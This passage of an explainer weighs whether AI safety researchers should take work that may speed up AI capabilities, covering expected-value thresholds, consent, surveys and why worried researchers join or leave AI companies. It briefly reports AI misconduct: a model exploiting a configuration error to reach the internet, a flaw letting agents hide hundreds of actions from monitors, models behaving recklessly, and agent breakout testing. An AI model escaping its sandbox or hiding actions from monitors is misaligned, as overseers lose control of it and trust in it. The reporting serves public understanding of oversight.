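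Bostrom and colleagues leave open who should vote. People who judged a project harmful may have stopped developing the skills to do it, so a vote among only those with the skills would favour going ahead. This could easily happen in AI, where people who think capabilities work is too dangerous tend to avoid the jobs where they would learn to do it. The people who would suffer the harm may also deserve a vote, even if they couldn't start the project themselves.

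*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that people who acted alone have often done great good, including Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who promoted hand-washing, and Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery. On this view, pressure to conform is already strong, and another rule favouring conformity would slow progress. People who want to stop a project should instead name the specific harm. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not support a general rule of conformity, although people may remember successful rebels more easily than failed ones.

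Armstrong (2016) argues in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the curse is more dangerous where society lacks protections against harmful mistakes. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should usually pass it on despite possible side effects, because later testing is designed to catch them. Such protections are missing for small risks of extreme harm, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and Armstrong thought future AI would fit all three descriptions.

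The argument therefore applies well to publishing a discovery that could greatly advance AI. It applies less well to most safety projects, because groups studying different questions do not each get a chance to release the same harmful result. For those projects, it mainly supports asking a few independent people for their estimates, a much milder demand than refusing the work.

### Clear rules and case-by-case judgment

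Expert 3 prefers a simple rule because few people can tell which problems are serial bottlenecks. If researchers can't identify the exceptions, most of the exceptions they make will be mistakes. A clear rule also spares people from having to argue with themselves about each project they may badly want to do.

Rules based on intentions are hard to enforce, because anyone can claim their capabilities work is a side effect of safety research. Soares admitted some people would, but he still thought his request was worth making because many others advance capabilities openly and on purpose. Expert 5's rule against publishing is easier to check, because anyone can see whether a company has released its research. But it doesn't stop the company from using a dangerous advance itself.

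Even a simple rule leaves difficult cases. A job seeker asked under *Request* whether it ruled out building websites for OpenAI, running computer systems at a less advanced company or working for a hedge fund that invests in AI. One reply recommended building products with existing AI, one of the most common jobs in the industry, but not doing support work for a company that advances capabilities. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, whom *I Would Have Solved Alignment* quotes, shares the replier's goal of slowing AI down but is more worried about products, because successful ones attract money for the next model.

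Case-by-case judgment relies on researchers' own estimates of the consequences, which may be wrong. Another commenter under *Request* complained that researchers could get away with saying "trust me", as if they had correctly estimated every consequence, even though intuition is unreliable in deep learning. This commenter wanted them to measure side effects, as Hendrycks and Mazeika propose. Such tests miss some effects, but they are clearer than a private estimate and allow more research than a ban would.

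A good compromise would set firm rules for actions that are easy to recognise and hard to reverse, such as publishing a large advance in capabilities, and judge other work case by case.

### Risk without consent

Some objections remain even if every estimate is correct. The people a project puts at risk haven't agreed to it, and a researcher may have no right to gamble with their lives even when the odds are good. A project that raises the risk of extinction by one in a million causes, in expectation, about 8,000 deaths among people now alive. Few people would let a researcher cause 8,000 certain deaths to prevent 9,000 others.

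One way to express this objection is to give harm that someone causes more weight than harm they fail to prevent. If caused harm counts w times as much, the tolerance threshold becomes B/(B + wH). When the harm and the benefit are the same size, a weight of 10 lowers the threshold from 50 percent to about 9 percent. Only an infinite weight lowers it to zero, so someone with strong moral objections to causing harm can be very cautious and still accept some risk.

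Banning every risk imposed without consent would forbid much of ordinary life, including flying aircraft over people who never agreed to the small chance of a crash. People usually accept such risks when they are small, when the rules are fair and when those who cause damage pay for it. Nobody could pay after an extinction, so one proposal is for AI companies to compensate everyone in advance. But if everyone had to accept the payment, a single person who refused every offer could stop the work, which is the reverse form of the unilateralist's curse.

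The objection is weaker against safety research than against training powerful models for profit. If a safety project lowers the overall risk of extinction, it also lowers that risk for the people who never agreed to it. It doesn't sacrifice one group to save another, as in the example with 8,000 and 9,000 deaths, because it would raise the risk to almost everyone in some ways and lower it by more in others.

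That defence depends on the estimate being right, and people who distrust it can fairly complain that nobody asked them. Their complaint is strongest when a company makes the estimate in secret. Publishing the reasoning and letting outsiders challenge it would leave less of the decision to people who profit from it, though it would not amount to consent.

Refusing to do research can also harm people who never agreed to the refusal. If researchers decline to develop a safety method that would have prevented a catastrophe, the people who die are as badly off as if someone had caused their deaths directly. Supporters of a strict rule can consider the omission less blameworthy, but they still have to count those deaths when comparing which policy is safer.

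### Ellen's case against safety jobs at AI companies

Remmelt Ellen applies the case for refusal to a particular set of jobs. Ellen (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, argues that safety researchers should not work at DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. This is a judgment that such work does harm on average, so it doesn't require any of the four strict rules. Ellen gives four reasons:

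- General safety methods can't catch up with models whose internal complexity and connections to the outside world keep growing.
- Safety tools help companies build and sell more useful models, and research on dangerous abilities can inspire colleagues to develop them.
- Competition changes what companies want, and managers can tell safety researchers to work on products or leave.
- A respected safety team helps a company recruit idealistic staff, lobby politicians and attract customers.

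80,000 Hours disagreed in the comments, saying that a job at one of these companies, even outside safety, could be the best career step for some people. Ellen objected that the organisation's job board presented such roles as ways to tackle the world's most pressing problems, and that many applicants would never read its warnings.

Another commenter argued that someone less skilled and less concerned about safety would take the job instead. The company would still use its safety team for publicity but would have fewer people who took the danger seriously. The commenter even favoured taking capabilities jobs, because managers might find it harder to dismiss an engineer's warning than one from the safety department.

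The reply is strong if one person acts alone, but Ellen is asking a whole community to refuse. If 80,000 Hours and similar organisations stopped recommending these companies, many people would learn that those organisations no longer trusted the companies. Ellen would rather see less talented people with worse reputations take the jobs, because the companies would then look less respectable. Like a strike, a boycott of this kind could work even though any one member could easily be replaced.

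Refusing would work only if many people took part and the damage to the companies' reputations hurt them more than losing safety staff hurt the public. The companies could probably hire other engineers, but those engineers might be less willing to delay a release. Ellen doesn't estimate either effect. The case for refusing is strongest for roles that mainly help a company sell its models or improve its image, and weakest for work that can stop a dangerous release and that nobody outside the company could do.

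## The beliefs and values that move the line

Two people could agree on everything a safety job at an AI company involves and still disagree about whether to take it. Similarly, people can accept the same facts about a research method and its likely users but expect different consequences, or feel responsible for different ones.

A project has positive expected value if its probability of harm, p, is below B/(B + H), where B is the benefit if it goes well and H is the harm if it goes badly. People's beliefs affect their estimates of these three quantities, and their values affect how much weight they give each one.

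Expert 6 in the 80,000 Hours collection suggests six questions to ask about work that advances capabilities. Each question mostly concerns one part of this formula, though the expert doesn't use it.

| Expert 6's question | What the answer mainly changes |
|---|---|
| Does the work remove a bottleneck on the way to AGI, such as the cost of training large models? | H |
| Does it lead others to invest more in AI? | H |
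| Does it use up an overhang in spending, so that growth is slower when AGI is near? | B |
| Does it make models more useful without making them more dangerous? | B |
| Does it make new alignment research possible? | B |
| Who will learn about it, and how will they use it? | p and H |

Expert 6 thinks publishing work that removes an AGI bottleneck is probably harmful, but not obviously so. Whether it is harmful depends on difficult judgments, such as how much experiments help alignment compared with theory. Someone who expects most progress to come from experiments will count a better model to study as a benefit, while someone who expects it to come from theory will mainly see that the work leaves less time before AGI.

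### How likely catastrophe is

A higher estimate of the danger leaves the threshold the same, even though it sounds like a reason for caution, because it raises B and H by the same factor. Doubling the estimated risk of extinction doubles both the value of a project that removes a thousandth of that risk and the harm of one that adds a thousandth.

The estimate matters more once people also count the good AI could do. About 5 million people die each month. Suppose advanced AI would prevent a fifth of those deaths, and getting it a month sooner adds 0.01 percentage points to the risk of extinction. The earlier arrival would prevent about a million deaths and cause 800,000 in expectation (0.0001 × 8 billion), so the side effect would be slightly beneficial. If it added 0.1 percentage points, it would cause 8 million deaths in expectation. Someone who also cares about future generations would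 reject even the smaller risk. The effects of AI in this example are invented, but they show how two people can disagree about whether faster progress is harmful at all.

### How hard alignment is

Beliefs about how hard alignment is mainly change B, and the benefit is largest for people who expect moderate difficulty. If alignment is easy, companies will probably manage it without extra help. If it is almost impossible in the time left, more research won't help much, and delay is worth more.

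People also disagree about what kind of problem AI safety is. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) argues that no single brilliant idea will make AI safe, and that developers will need several layers of imperfect protection and a lot of work before and after release. On that view, practical research on current systems is a large part of the solution, even though it has commercial side effects. Soares expects the hardest problems to need years of serial work, so he would give the same research a lower B. Expert 9 calls it extremely irresponsible to speed up AI on the theory that alignment is mainly an engineering problem that better models will help solve.

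Amodei's position is closer to the engineering view. He says that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI, and that the right choices could make the risks very small. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, from the newsletter thezvi, replies that he asserts this without arguing for it, but accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. The accidents of 2026 fit both views. Better isolation would have prevented much of the damage, but Anthropic also found that its models had behaved recklessly.

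### Whether current methods will carry over

A method may work on current models and fail on stronger ones. Someone who expects this will give a higher p, because companies may trust the method after it has stopped working.

*Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (Dai, 2025) offers a related explanation for why safety researchers disagree. Dai calls a problem legible if it is obvious enough that company leaders and governments are unlikely to allow a release until it is solved. Illegible problems are obscure or hard to understand, so leaders may release a model without noticing them. Solving a legible problem therefore brings the release closer and leaves less time to work on the illegible ones. Dai concludes that work on legible problems has low or even negative expected value, and that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

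The argument assumes that leaders stop for obvious problems. One commenter doubted this, pointing out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself MechaHitler. The commenter also worried that the obvious problems may be the most important ones, in which case Dai's advice would move scarce talent to fruitless topics.

OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 fits Dai's assumption better. It paused training after a model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet in September, and resumed 11 days later, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. In between, it had AI agents try to break out of its research systems and fixed the flaws they found. This is the pattern Dai worries about, in which an obvious problem stops training and solving it allows training to restart.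 Outsiders can't easily tell whether less obvious problems remained.

### How long is left

Short timelines reduce the benefit of research that takes many years to become useful. Their effect on H depends on whether the research shortens the timeline by a percentage or by a fixed amount. A project that speeds up all progress by 1 percent takes about 18 days off a five-year timeline and 72 days off a twenty-year one, the same share of each. A project that brings AGI two weeks closer on either timeline removes four times as large a share of the five-year one.

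Expert 7 thinks timelines are short, so people should be sceptical of capabilities-advancing research unless it has a big payoff of another kind. This scepticism makes most sense when the harm would come quickly and the benefit depends on a long chain of events. Expert 4 notes that short timelines can also have an advantage, because fewer developers may be building AGI at the critical time.

Expected timelines for advanced AI have shortened. In a 2024 survey by the company AE Studio, most of the alignment researchers who responded did not expect AGI within five years. By July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that those companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The signatories know the technology well but may overrate their own products.

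This also weakens an older argument for tolerating side effects. Several years ago, Expert 8 thought that shortening timelines then reduced safety only a little, and that being in a better position closer to the critical period mattered more. If that period has now begun, the same reasoning supports more caution about speeding up AI.

### Whether the world could use extra time

Losing a month does little harm if people would have wasted it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. If he is right, a few extra weeks would do little to help a legislature.

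Companies can use pauses in training for safety work. OpenAI spent part of its two-week pause in August expanding its monitoring of models, which adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). In November, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks. The company moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to areas such as safety, monitoring and compliance, and fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

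Six weeks is slightly longer than the five weeks that Christiano estimates would be lost to a decade of work by a much larger safety field. But Anthropic's rivals did not have to wait, and Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research.

These pauses are good evidence that companies can improve their security in a few weeks, but much weaker evidence that more time would solve alignment. Even the security gains are uncertain. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research found a flaw in OpenAI's internal system that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from its monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

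### Good faith between companies

Expert 11 in the 80,000 Hours collection looks for a different kind of benefit, because they think the risk depends mainly on whether the first two to five companies to build transformative AI can deal honestly with each other and the public. The companies would need enough trust to agree on rules and to stop many smaller developers from acting rashly.

Expert 11 proposes a unit called a "1% good-faith contribution." It means lowering by 1 percent, without deception, one major company's estimate of the chance that a rival will turn on it after getting transformative AI first. Expert 11 thinks a contribution of about 1 percent would justify taking a capabilities job at a major company, 0.1 percent might be too little, and 10 percent is more than enough. Nobody can measure these contributions, and Expert 11 advises people who can't judge such social effects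 to stay out of capabilities research.

This belief raises B for a safety project that helps companies trust each other, for instance by letting them check each other's promises. It could also lower H, since companies that can agree to slow down can make up for the time lost to a project.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development within nine hours of each other in September 2026. Expert 11 had this kind of cooperation in mind, but an endorsement is easy to give. Anthropic and OpenAI also promised outside evaluators the same sort of access that employees have. According to thezvi, they have given evaluators access but limited it, partly to protect their intellectual property.

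### One project and two verdicts

Suppose a team has found a way to train AI agents to stay within the permissions they have been given, and wants to publish it. Ana and Ben agree on the following facts, in which one unit is a one-in-a-million change in the risk of extinction:

- If the method works on much stronger systems, it will lower the risk by 50 units.
- If it fails on them, companies will trust unsafe agents and the risk will rise by 20 units.
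- Either way, agents will become more useful and dangerous AI will arrive two days sooner.

Ana thinks safety is mostly engineering, so she expects the method to keep working on stronger systems. She thinks AGI is 15 years away and that governments would do little with extra time. Ben thinks stronger systems will fail in new ways, that AGI is about four years away, and that companies and governments have just begun to use their time well. All the numbers are invented.

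| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the method carries over | 70% | 20% |
| Risk added by each lost day | 2 | 20 |
| Net benefit if it carries over (B) | 50 − 4 = 46 | 50 − 40 = 10 |
| Net harm if it fails (H) | 20 + 4 = 24 | 20 + 40 = 60 |
| Tolerance threshold, B/(B + H) | 66% | 14% |
| Probability of harm (p) | 30% | 80% |
| Expected reduction in risk | 25 | −46 |

Ana should publish and Ben should not, although neither has made a mistake in reasoning. Changing only one of Ben's beliefs wouldn't change his decision. If Ana convinced him that the method has a 70 percent chance of carrying over, he would still expect the project to raise the risk by 11 units. If she instead convinced him that a lost day adds 2 units, he would expect the project to raise the risk by 10. The project looks good only to someone who shares both of Ana's beliefs, so people can argue about one of them for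 a long time without anyone changing their decision.

### Whether causing harm is worse than allowing it

Even people who share all of Ana's beliefs might not publish. Philippa Foot's *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967) compares two ways of saving five patients. Doctors may give a scarce drug to five people who each need a little of it, even if a sixth person who needs the whole supply then dies. But they may not kill someone to make a serum that would save the five. One person dies in each case, and Foot explained the difference by arguing that the duty not to injure people is stronger than the duty to help them.

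James Rachels (1975) argued in *Active and Passive Euthanasia* that the difference between killing and letting die doesn't matter in itself. He imagined two men who each stand to inherit money if a young cousin dies. One drowns the boy in the bath. The other plans to do the same, but the boy slips and hits his head, and the man watches him drown. Rachels thought the second man was no better than the first.

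Ana expects to prevent 35 units of risk (0.7 × 50) and to cause 10 (0.3 × 20 + 4). If she agrees with Rachels, she should publish. If she gives extra weight to harm she causes, she should still publish unless she counts it more than 3.5 times as heavily as harm she prevents.

It is also unclear whether speeding up AI counts as causing harm in Foot's sense. She thought a person could allow harm either by failing to stop a sequence of events or by removing an obstacle that holds it back. Research that removes an AGI bottleneck looks like the second, because other people are already racing towards AGI. But the researcher has also built a missing piece of AGI, which is more than removing an obstacle, so someone with Foot's values could reasonably judge it either way.

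### Small chances of losing everything

Hans Jonas (1979) argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* that nobody may ever gamble with humanity's existence. Taken literally, this would rule out both publishing Ana's method and withholding it, since either choice carries some risk of extinction.

A milder view, which Lara Buchak defends in *Risk and Rationality* (2013), allows people to give extra weight to bad outcomes. In her theory, a person values a gamble by starting with the worst outcome and adding the possible improvement, multiplied by a function of its probability. A cautious person might square the probability. Suppose a project has a 90 percent chance of gaining 1 unit and a 10 percent chance of losing 5. Its expected value is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4, but the cautious person values it at −5 + 0.9² × 6 = −0.14 and turns it down.

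This kind of caution doesn't affect the choice if the only possible outcomes are that humanity survives or dies out, because a cautious person and a bold one will both choose whatever makes survival more likely. Buchak's theory would matter if the project also had other effects, such as curing diseases sooner while slightly raising the risk of extinction. A cautious person would then require more cures to accept the same risk.

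Others would ignore very small probabilities. Bradley Monton (2019) defends a version of this in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*. Someone who ignored every chance below one in ten thousand would ignore both the benefit and the harm of Ana's project. If a thousand teams reasoned like this, they could together change the risk by several percentage points without any team having considered its own effect.

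### Answering for what others do

Most of the harm in Ana's project would come from companies that trust the method too much or release products sooner. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism*, Bernard Williams (1973) described George, a chemist who needs a job and is offered one at a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, someone keener will take the job and push the research faster. Williams thought George could rightly refuse, because people are more responsible for what they do than for what they could have prevented.

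Researchers can use this idea to defend opposite choices. One may refuse to contribute to a dangerous industry even if someone worse takes the job. Another may publish a safety method and say that any misuse is the company's fault. The second position is hard to hold consistently, because the method's benefits also depend on what companies do with it. A researcher who takes credit when companies use the method well should also accept some blame for predictable misuse.

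TW123, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, suspects that many arguments about whether research is "alignment" or "capabilities" are about whether the researcher is a good person. TW123 would rather ask whether the work is likely to lower existential risk, including through its effect on timelines, and whether it would get enough support from companies, governments or others anyway. These questions work well for someone who cares only about consequences, but answering them wouldn't settle George's case.

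### What surveys have found

The most relevant survey is AE Studio's, reported in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024). It covered about 125 alignment researchers, recruited almost entirely through posts on LessWrong. Respondents generally disagreed with the statement "Alignment research that has some probability of also advancing capabilities should not be done," although they had expected the community to see alignment and capabilities work as incompatible.

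This suggests that few alignment researchers support the strictest rule, but it doesn't show how much risk they would accept. "Some probability" could mean one in a million or nine in ten, and advancing capabilities isn't the same as doing net harm. Someone who would accept a 5 percent risk of net harm could disagree with the statement as strongly as someone who would accept 50 percent.

More than 60 percent of the same group supported "pausing or dramatically slowing AI development", according to *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, a longer account of the project. Berg acknowledged that this wording groups people who want a full pause with those who want only a slowdown. Berg and colleagues think respondents opposed a ban on risky alignment research because they believed capabilities were already advancing so fast that such research would add little. If so, respondents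 judged H in the formula to be small. They might instead have judged B to be large, but the survey had no question about their reasons.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed a broader group of 111 AI experts. About 10 percent of the 1,090 people he emailed replied, and only about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship. None of the survey's nine statements was about whether people should do research that might advance capabilities. The closest, with which 17 percent agreed, was nearly the opposite complaint: "Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time".

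The survey is more useful for understanding the beliefs behind the dispute. About 43 percent of respondents agreed that "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5, safety researchers averaged 1.57 and people in industry 3.57. Field also found that opinions clustered around two views of AI, as a tool people can control and as an agent they can't. Experts who knew more about safety concepts were less likely to call the risks overstated, but familiarity with one central concept accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation (a correlation of −0.23). The link may also exist because worried people read more about safety.

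In Field's survey, 23 percent of respondents said people should build AGI as fast as possible, 28 percent said soon, 42 percent said eventually but not soon, and 7 percent said never. The first two groups, about half of the respondents, might therefore welcome a side effect that brings AGI closer, while most of AE Studio's respondents would probably count it as a harm.

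## How researchers sort themselves by tolerance for risk

Survey results on AI researchers' views vary widely with who is surveyed, partly because people with different views end up in different jobs. Someone who thinks a month of faster progress hardly matters can work comfortably at a company that trains the largest models, while someone who thinks every month matters a great deal may never apply. Consensus within an AI company, or among its critics, is therefore weaker evidence about the risk than it seems.

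Three processes can separate people in this way:

- Self-selection: people choose work whose risks they already accept.
- Exit: people who object to an employer's work leave, or turn down a job they would otherwise have taken.
- Drift: colleagues, pay and daily work change the beliefs of the people who stay.

Suppose ten researchers at a company rate their worry about its work from 1 to 10, and each gives a different score. The average is 5.5. If the four with scores above 6 leave, the average falls to 3.5, although nobody has changed their mind. If those four all join the same non-profit, the ten researchers now work in two groups, one averaging 3.5 and the other 8.5.

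People leaving can also change decisions. Suppose the company cancels a project if at least half the team has a score above 5. Five of the original ten do, so the company would have cancelled it. Only one of the remaining six does, so the project goes ahead.

Drift could also lower the company's average from 5.5 to 3.5, if all ten stayed and became two points less worried on average. To tell drift from exit, someone would have to survey the same people when they join, while they work there and after they leave. Nobody seems to have published such a survey of AI companies, so the evidence is mostly impressions and individual cases.

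### Choosing where to work

Beliefs about timelines influence where safety researchers work. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the Alignment Research Center, says many avoid academic publishing because people who expect AGI to take off within two years don't want to spend that time writing papers. Krueger says many researchers also feel they have to work in industry to study the best models, although some company employees report having little more access than academics. Expecting AGI soon therefore draws some researchers towards AI companies, even though it is also a reason to worry about speeding AI up.

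Employers also sort researchers through hiring. 80,000 Hours tells applicants that most staff will be honest about the good their company does, but warns that they are "selected for their belief in the company's decisions". In the comments under *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, Shah discussed a similar idea, that safety-minded people join organisations that think safety is easy because those organisations are hiring. He pointed out that this wouldn't show that these people go on to work on capabilities or that biased arguments had persuaded them.

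Some people decline work they think is good on balance. Another commenter there thought Anthropic's plan would probably do more good than harm, but felt too uneasy to take part. Conjecture asked why someone would turn down a plan with good expected results. If many people feel this unease, the work goes to people who don't, some of whom may have thought about it less.

People also move from cautious organisations to less cautious ones. In April 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, who had apologised for Epoch AI's secrecy about FrontierMath, founded Mechanize with two former Epoch colleagues, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett. Mechanize builds training environments for AI agents and aims to automate all work. Barnett had publicly argued against an AI pause in 2023, so his move looks more like self-selection than a change of views at a new employer. Outsiders can't tell how much his years at Epoch had shaped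 that opinion.

Funders' tolerance for risk also affects which projects they support. A manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, which funds work on existential risk, said its grant-makers were more optimistic than most LessWrong users about alignment methods for today's kinds of AI. The manager thought working safety researchers held similar views, but expected these methods to have larger side effects on capabilities than other alignment research. So a project that many LessWrong users would reject may still get a grant.

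The manager also doubted that any project aimed at the long-term future could have much more than a 60 or 70 percent chance of doing good. Donors with good judgment who cared only about avoiding side effects could probably do better by choosing projects themselves. The fund was trying to improve its records of harmful grants, but the manager couldn't yet name the ten worst.

A few funders pay for much of the field, so their tolerance for risk matters more than any one researcher's. According to Transformer, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. It is also the main funder of Transformer and the largest funder of 80,000 Hours, so advice and journalism about the field also depend partly on its money. If Coefficient Giving became stricter about side effects, the mix of projects would change even if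 no researcher changed their mind.

### The people who leave

Disagreements about safety have led several groups to leave OpenAI. 80,000 Hours says seven people left in 2021 to start Anthropic, partly because of different views on safety. In spring 2024, several senior members of the superalignment team, which studied how to control much more capable AI, also left. They complained of too little support, and OpenAI had reportedly not given them the computing power it had promised. OpenAI then dissolved the team.

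These departures probably left OpenAI with a less worried staff. But the people who left in 2021 created a leading competitor, so cautious people leaving doesn't necessarily slow the race. Others gained influence elsewhere. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* cites Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the influential forecast *AI 2027*, and Jade Leung, now chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute.

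Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it. The agreements also barred them from acknowledging that the agreements existed. When people who leave can't explain why, everyone else hears mostly from those who were content to stay, and the company's staff may look more united than they were.

High pay has the opposite effect, because it keeps some worried people in their jobs. Companies often reward employees for staying several years, and some people stay longer than they think they should. A low resignation rate is therefore poor evidence that employees approve of the work.

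People with strict views can also be missing from accounts of what the field believes. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, one interviewer spoke to 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer wanted a range of opinions and approached staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but none were available. Many interviewees criticised the institute. All 17 were at least somewhat convinced that AI poses an existential risk.

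Some interviewees thought the field had been wrong to support the leading AI companies, which set off a race, while others thought it had been wrong to campaign for a pause. Including the institute's staff could easily have changed the balance between these complaints, so the interviews show that the field is divided but not how many people are on each side.

### Whether a workplace changes people

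In the 80,000 Hours collection, Expert 1 warns that staff at AI companies "systematically have or develop" optimistic views, which covers both self-selection and drift. Expert 1 doesn't say how many people changed their minds after joining.

Expert 4 describes drift more precisely. Someone goes to OpenAI or DeepMind to learn, makes friends with AI researchers and comes to appreciate what the systems can do. Eventually this person says the risk is overblown, without having heard an argument that would have persuaded them at the start. Expert 4 wouldn't be surprised to hear of such a case but doesn't report a real one.

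The example suggests a way to tell drift from learning. People who join an AI company may see good arguments and evidence they couldn't have seen outside, and some of them should become less worried. If they can give a reason that would have convinced their earlier selves, they have probably learned something. Otherwise, their surroundings are a more likely explanation for the change.

A company can also change what people do without changing what they believe. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for anything unflattering, and that researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to be able to publish. Some companies have encouraged applicants for safety roles to try other jobs. In both cases, a worried person may end up doing work that a less worried person would have chosen.

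Cautious communities can also cause researchers' views to drift. Many safety researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area live with, date and work with each other. Critics of research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, think that a tight-knit group of worried researchers may see more evidence of it than there is. A researcher who leaves an AI company for a safety non-profit may therefore still face social pressure, though of a different kind.

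Conjecture and Shah disagree about incentives, partly over which pressures are stronger. One commenter agreed with Conjecture that the incentives favour capabilities work, and said they badly wanted to be wrong about the danger and had to work to resist wishful thinking.

Shah, who had mostly felt pressure in the other direction, suggested two further motives that keep alignment researchers away from capabilities work. Some are uncomfortable contributing to something that could end humanity, and some prefer philosophical or mathematical puzzles to engineering. He accepted that Conjecture might face different pressures. Both descriptions could be accurate, because people mostly notice the pressures in their own workplaces. If capabilities teams reward enthusiasm and safety teams reward caution, the two groups will drift further apart than self-selection had already placed them. In that case,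 Conjecture's argument for stricter standards applies most strongly to the people who are least likely to accept it.

### The employees' letter

Many people who want the option to slow AI down still work at AI companies, which suggests that the most worried people don't always leave. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* when it came out on 28 July 2026. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, as well as Shah, Nanda and Carlsmith.

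Some people at AI companies were very worried, including some who work on capabilities. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was in a deadly race and had to coordinate to survive. Geoff Penington, also of OpenAI, said he used to wish it were easier to find big improvements in training, but now half wished it were harder.

But people could sign the letter without agreeing on much. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the letter asks for preparation rather than an immediate slowdown, and it avoids spelling out the full danger so that people with different views can sign. One signer said he wasn't in favour of stopping. Soares criticised the letter for playing down the risk of extinction.

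The signers also weren't defying their employers. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports. In 2024 only 13 current and former employees signed a letter asking AI companies to allow more criticism, and six of them stayed anonymous, according to The Hill. Many more people signed in 2026, probably because they were more worried, but also because the companies supported the request. Even so, a copy of the signatory list for *Pacing the Frontier* shows that 267 of the first 1,134 signers, or almost a quarter, withheld their names.

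About 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed the letter by that evening, compared with 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google's AI division, according to a rough count that thezvi reproduces, which uses employee numbers from LinkedIn. This fits the idea that worried people choose Anthropic, but signing may also have been easier there because the chief executive had signed. About 96 percent of the staff counted at the three companies had not signed, and nobody knows how many of them disagreed with the letter, hadn't seen it or considered it too weak.

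Equally worried people can also differ in how much risk they tolerate. According to the letter, each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. An employee who believes this may think the work is dangerous but keep doing it because rivals would continue anyway, and hope that everyone will agree to slow down together. A researcher who is just as worried but feels more responsible for their own contribution may refuse the same job.

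At least one signer, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, has since resigned. He left in September 2026, before his shares had vested, and warned that AI could kill all humans, according to NDTV. The letter shows that many worried people were working at AI companies in July, but it doesn't show that they will stay.

### Refusing and joining

If a funder or professional group wants a field to keep to a particular level of risk but only asks researchers to avoid risky work, the most cautious will comply and the others will carry on. Unless funders or employers enforce the request, it will change who does the work more than how much of it gets done.

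Whether refusal leaves the work to careless people depends on how easily a company can replace those who refuse. In the example with ten researchers, if the company fills the four vacancies with people whose worry scores also average 3.5, the team is as large as before but less careful. If it can't find anyone suitable, the team is just as unworried but 40 percent smaller, so it probably gets less done.

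80,000 Hours doubts that people who refuse harmful work are easy to replace. An employer usually hires the person it expects to do the job best, and high salaries and fast hiring suggest that talent is scarce. Refusing should therefore reduce harmful work somewhat. But by the same argument, when a careful person refuses a safety job, the company probably gets worse safety research. Ellen would accept that loss to damage the companies' reputations.

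Expert 3 thinks conscientious people would have a good influence on the culture around AI if they generally refused capabilities jobs, and that anyone who takes one weakens that influence. The influence depends on how many people refuse. One refusal may go unnoticed, but a company would find it hard to explain to its remaining staff why hundreds of respected researchers had refused.

The case for joining depends partly on whether worried employees can influence decisions. 80,000 Hours says OpenAI staff have raised concerns about the company's political activities and obtained clarifications and commitments. But when OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023 for allegedly being dishonest, employees threatened to leave, and he regained control. Staff had great power in that dispute, but a worried minority can't assume that its colleagues will use such power for safety.

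80,000 Hours sums up its advice on working at AI companies as "it's complicated" in its main guide to these jobs, which was last substantially updated in August 2024 and was still in use in September 2026. It considers some roles in safety research, governance and information security among the best ways to reduce the risk. It advises people to avoid most other jobs at these companies, including building more powerful models, marketing and fundraising, unless they feel very confident in the company's leadership. Its rule of thumb, which allows exceptions, is that people shouldn't do work whose primary effect is to speed up transformative AI.

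Expert 4 favours taking a capabilities job to learn skills if the person guards against drift, but would take one to lobby for safety only if the job is very senior. That advice makes sense if a company influences its junior employees much more than they influence it.

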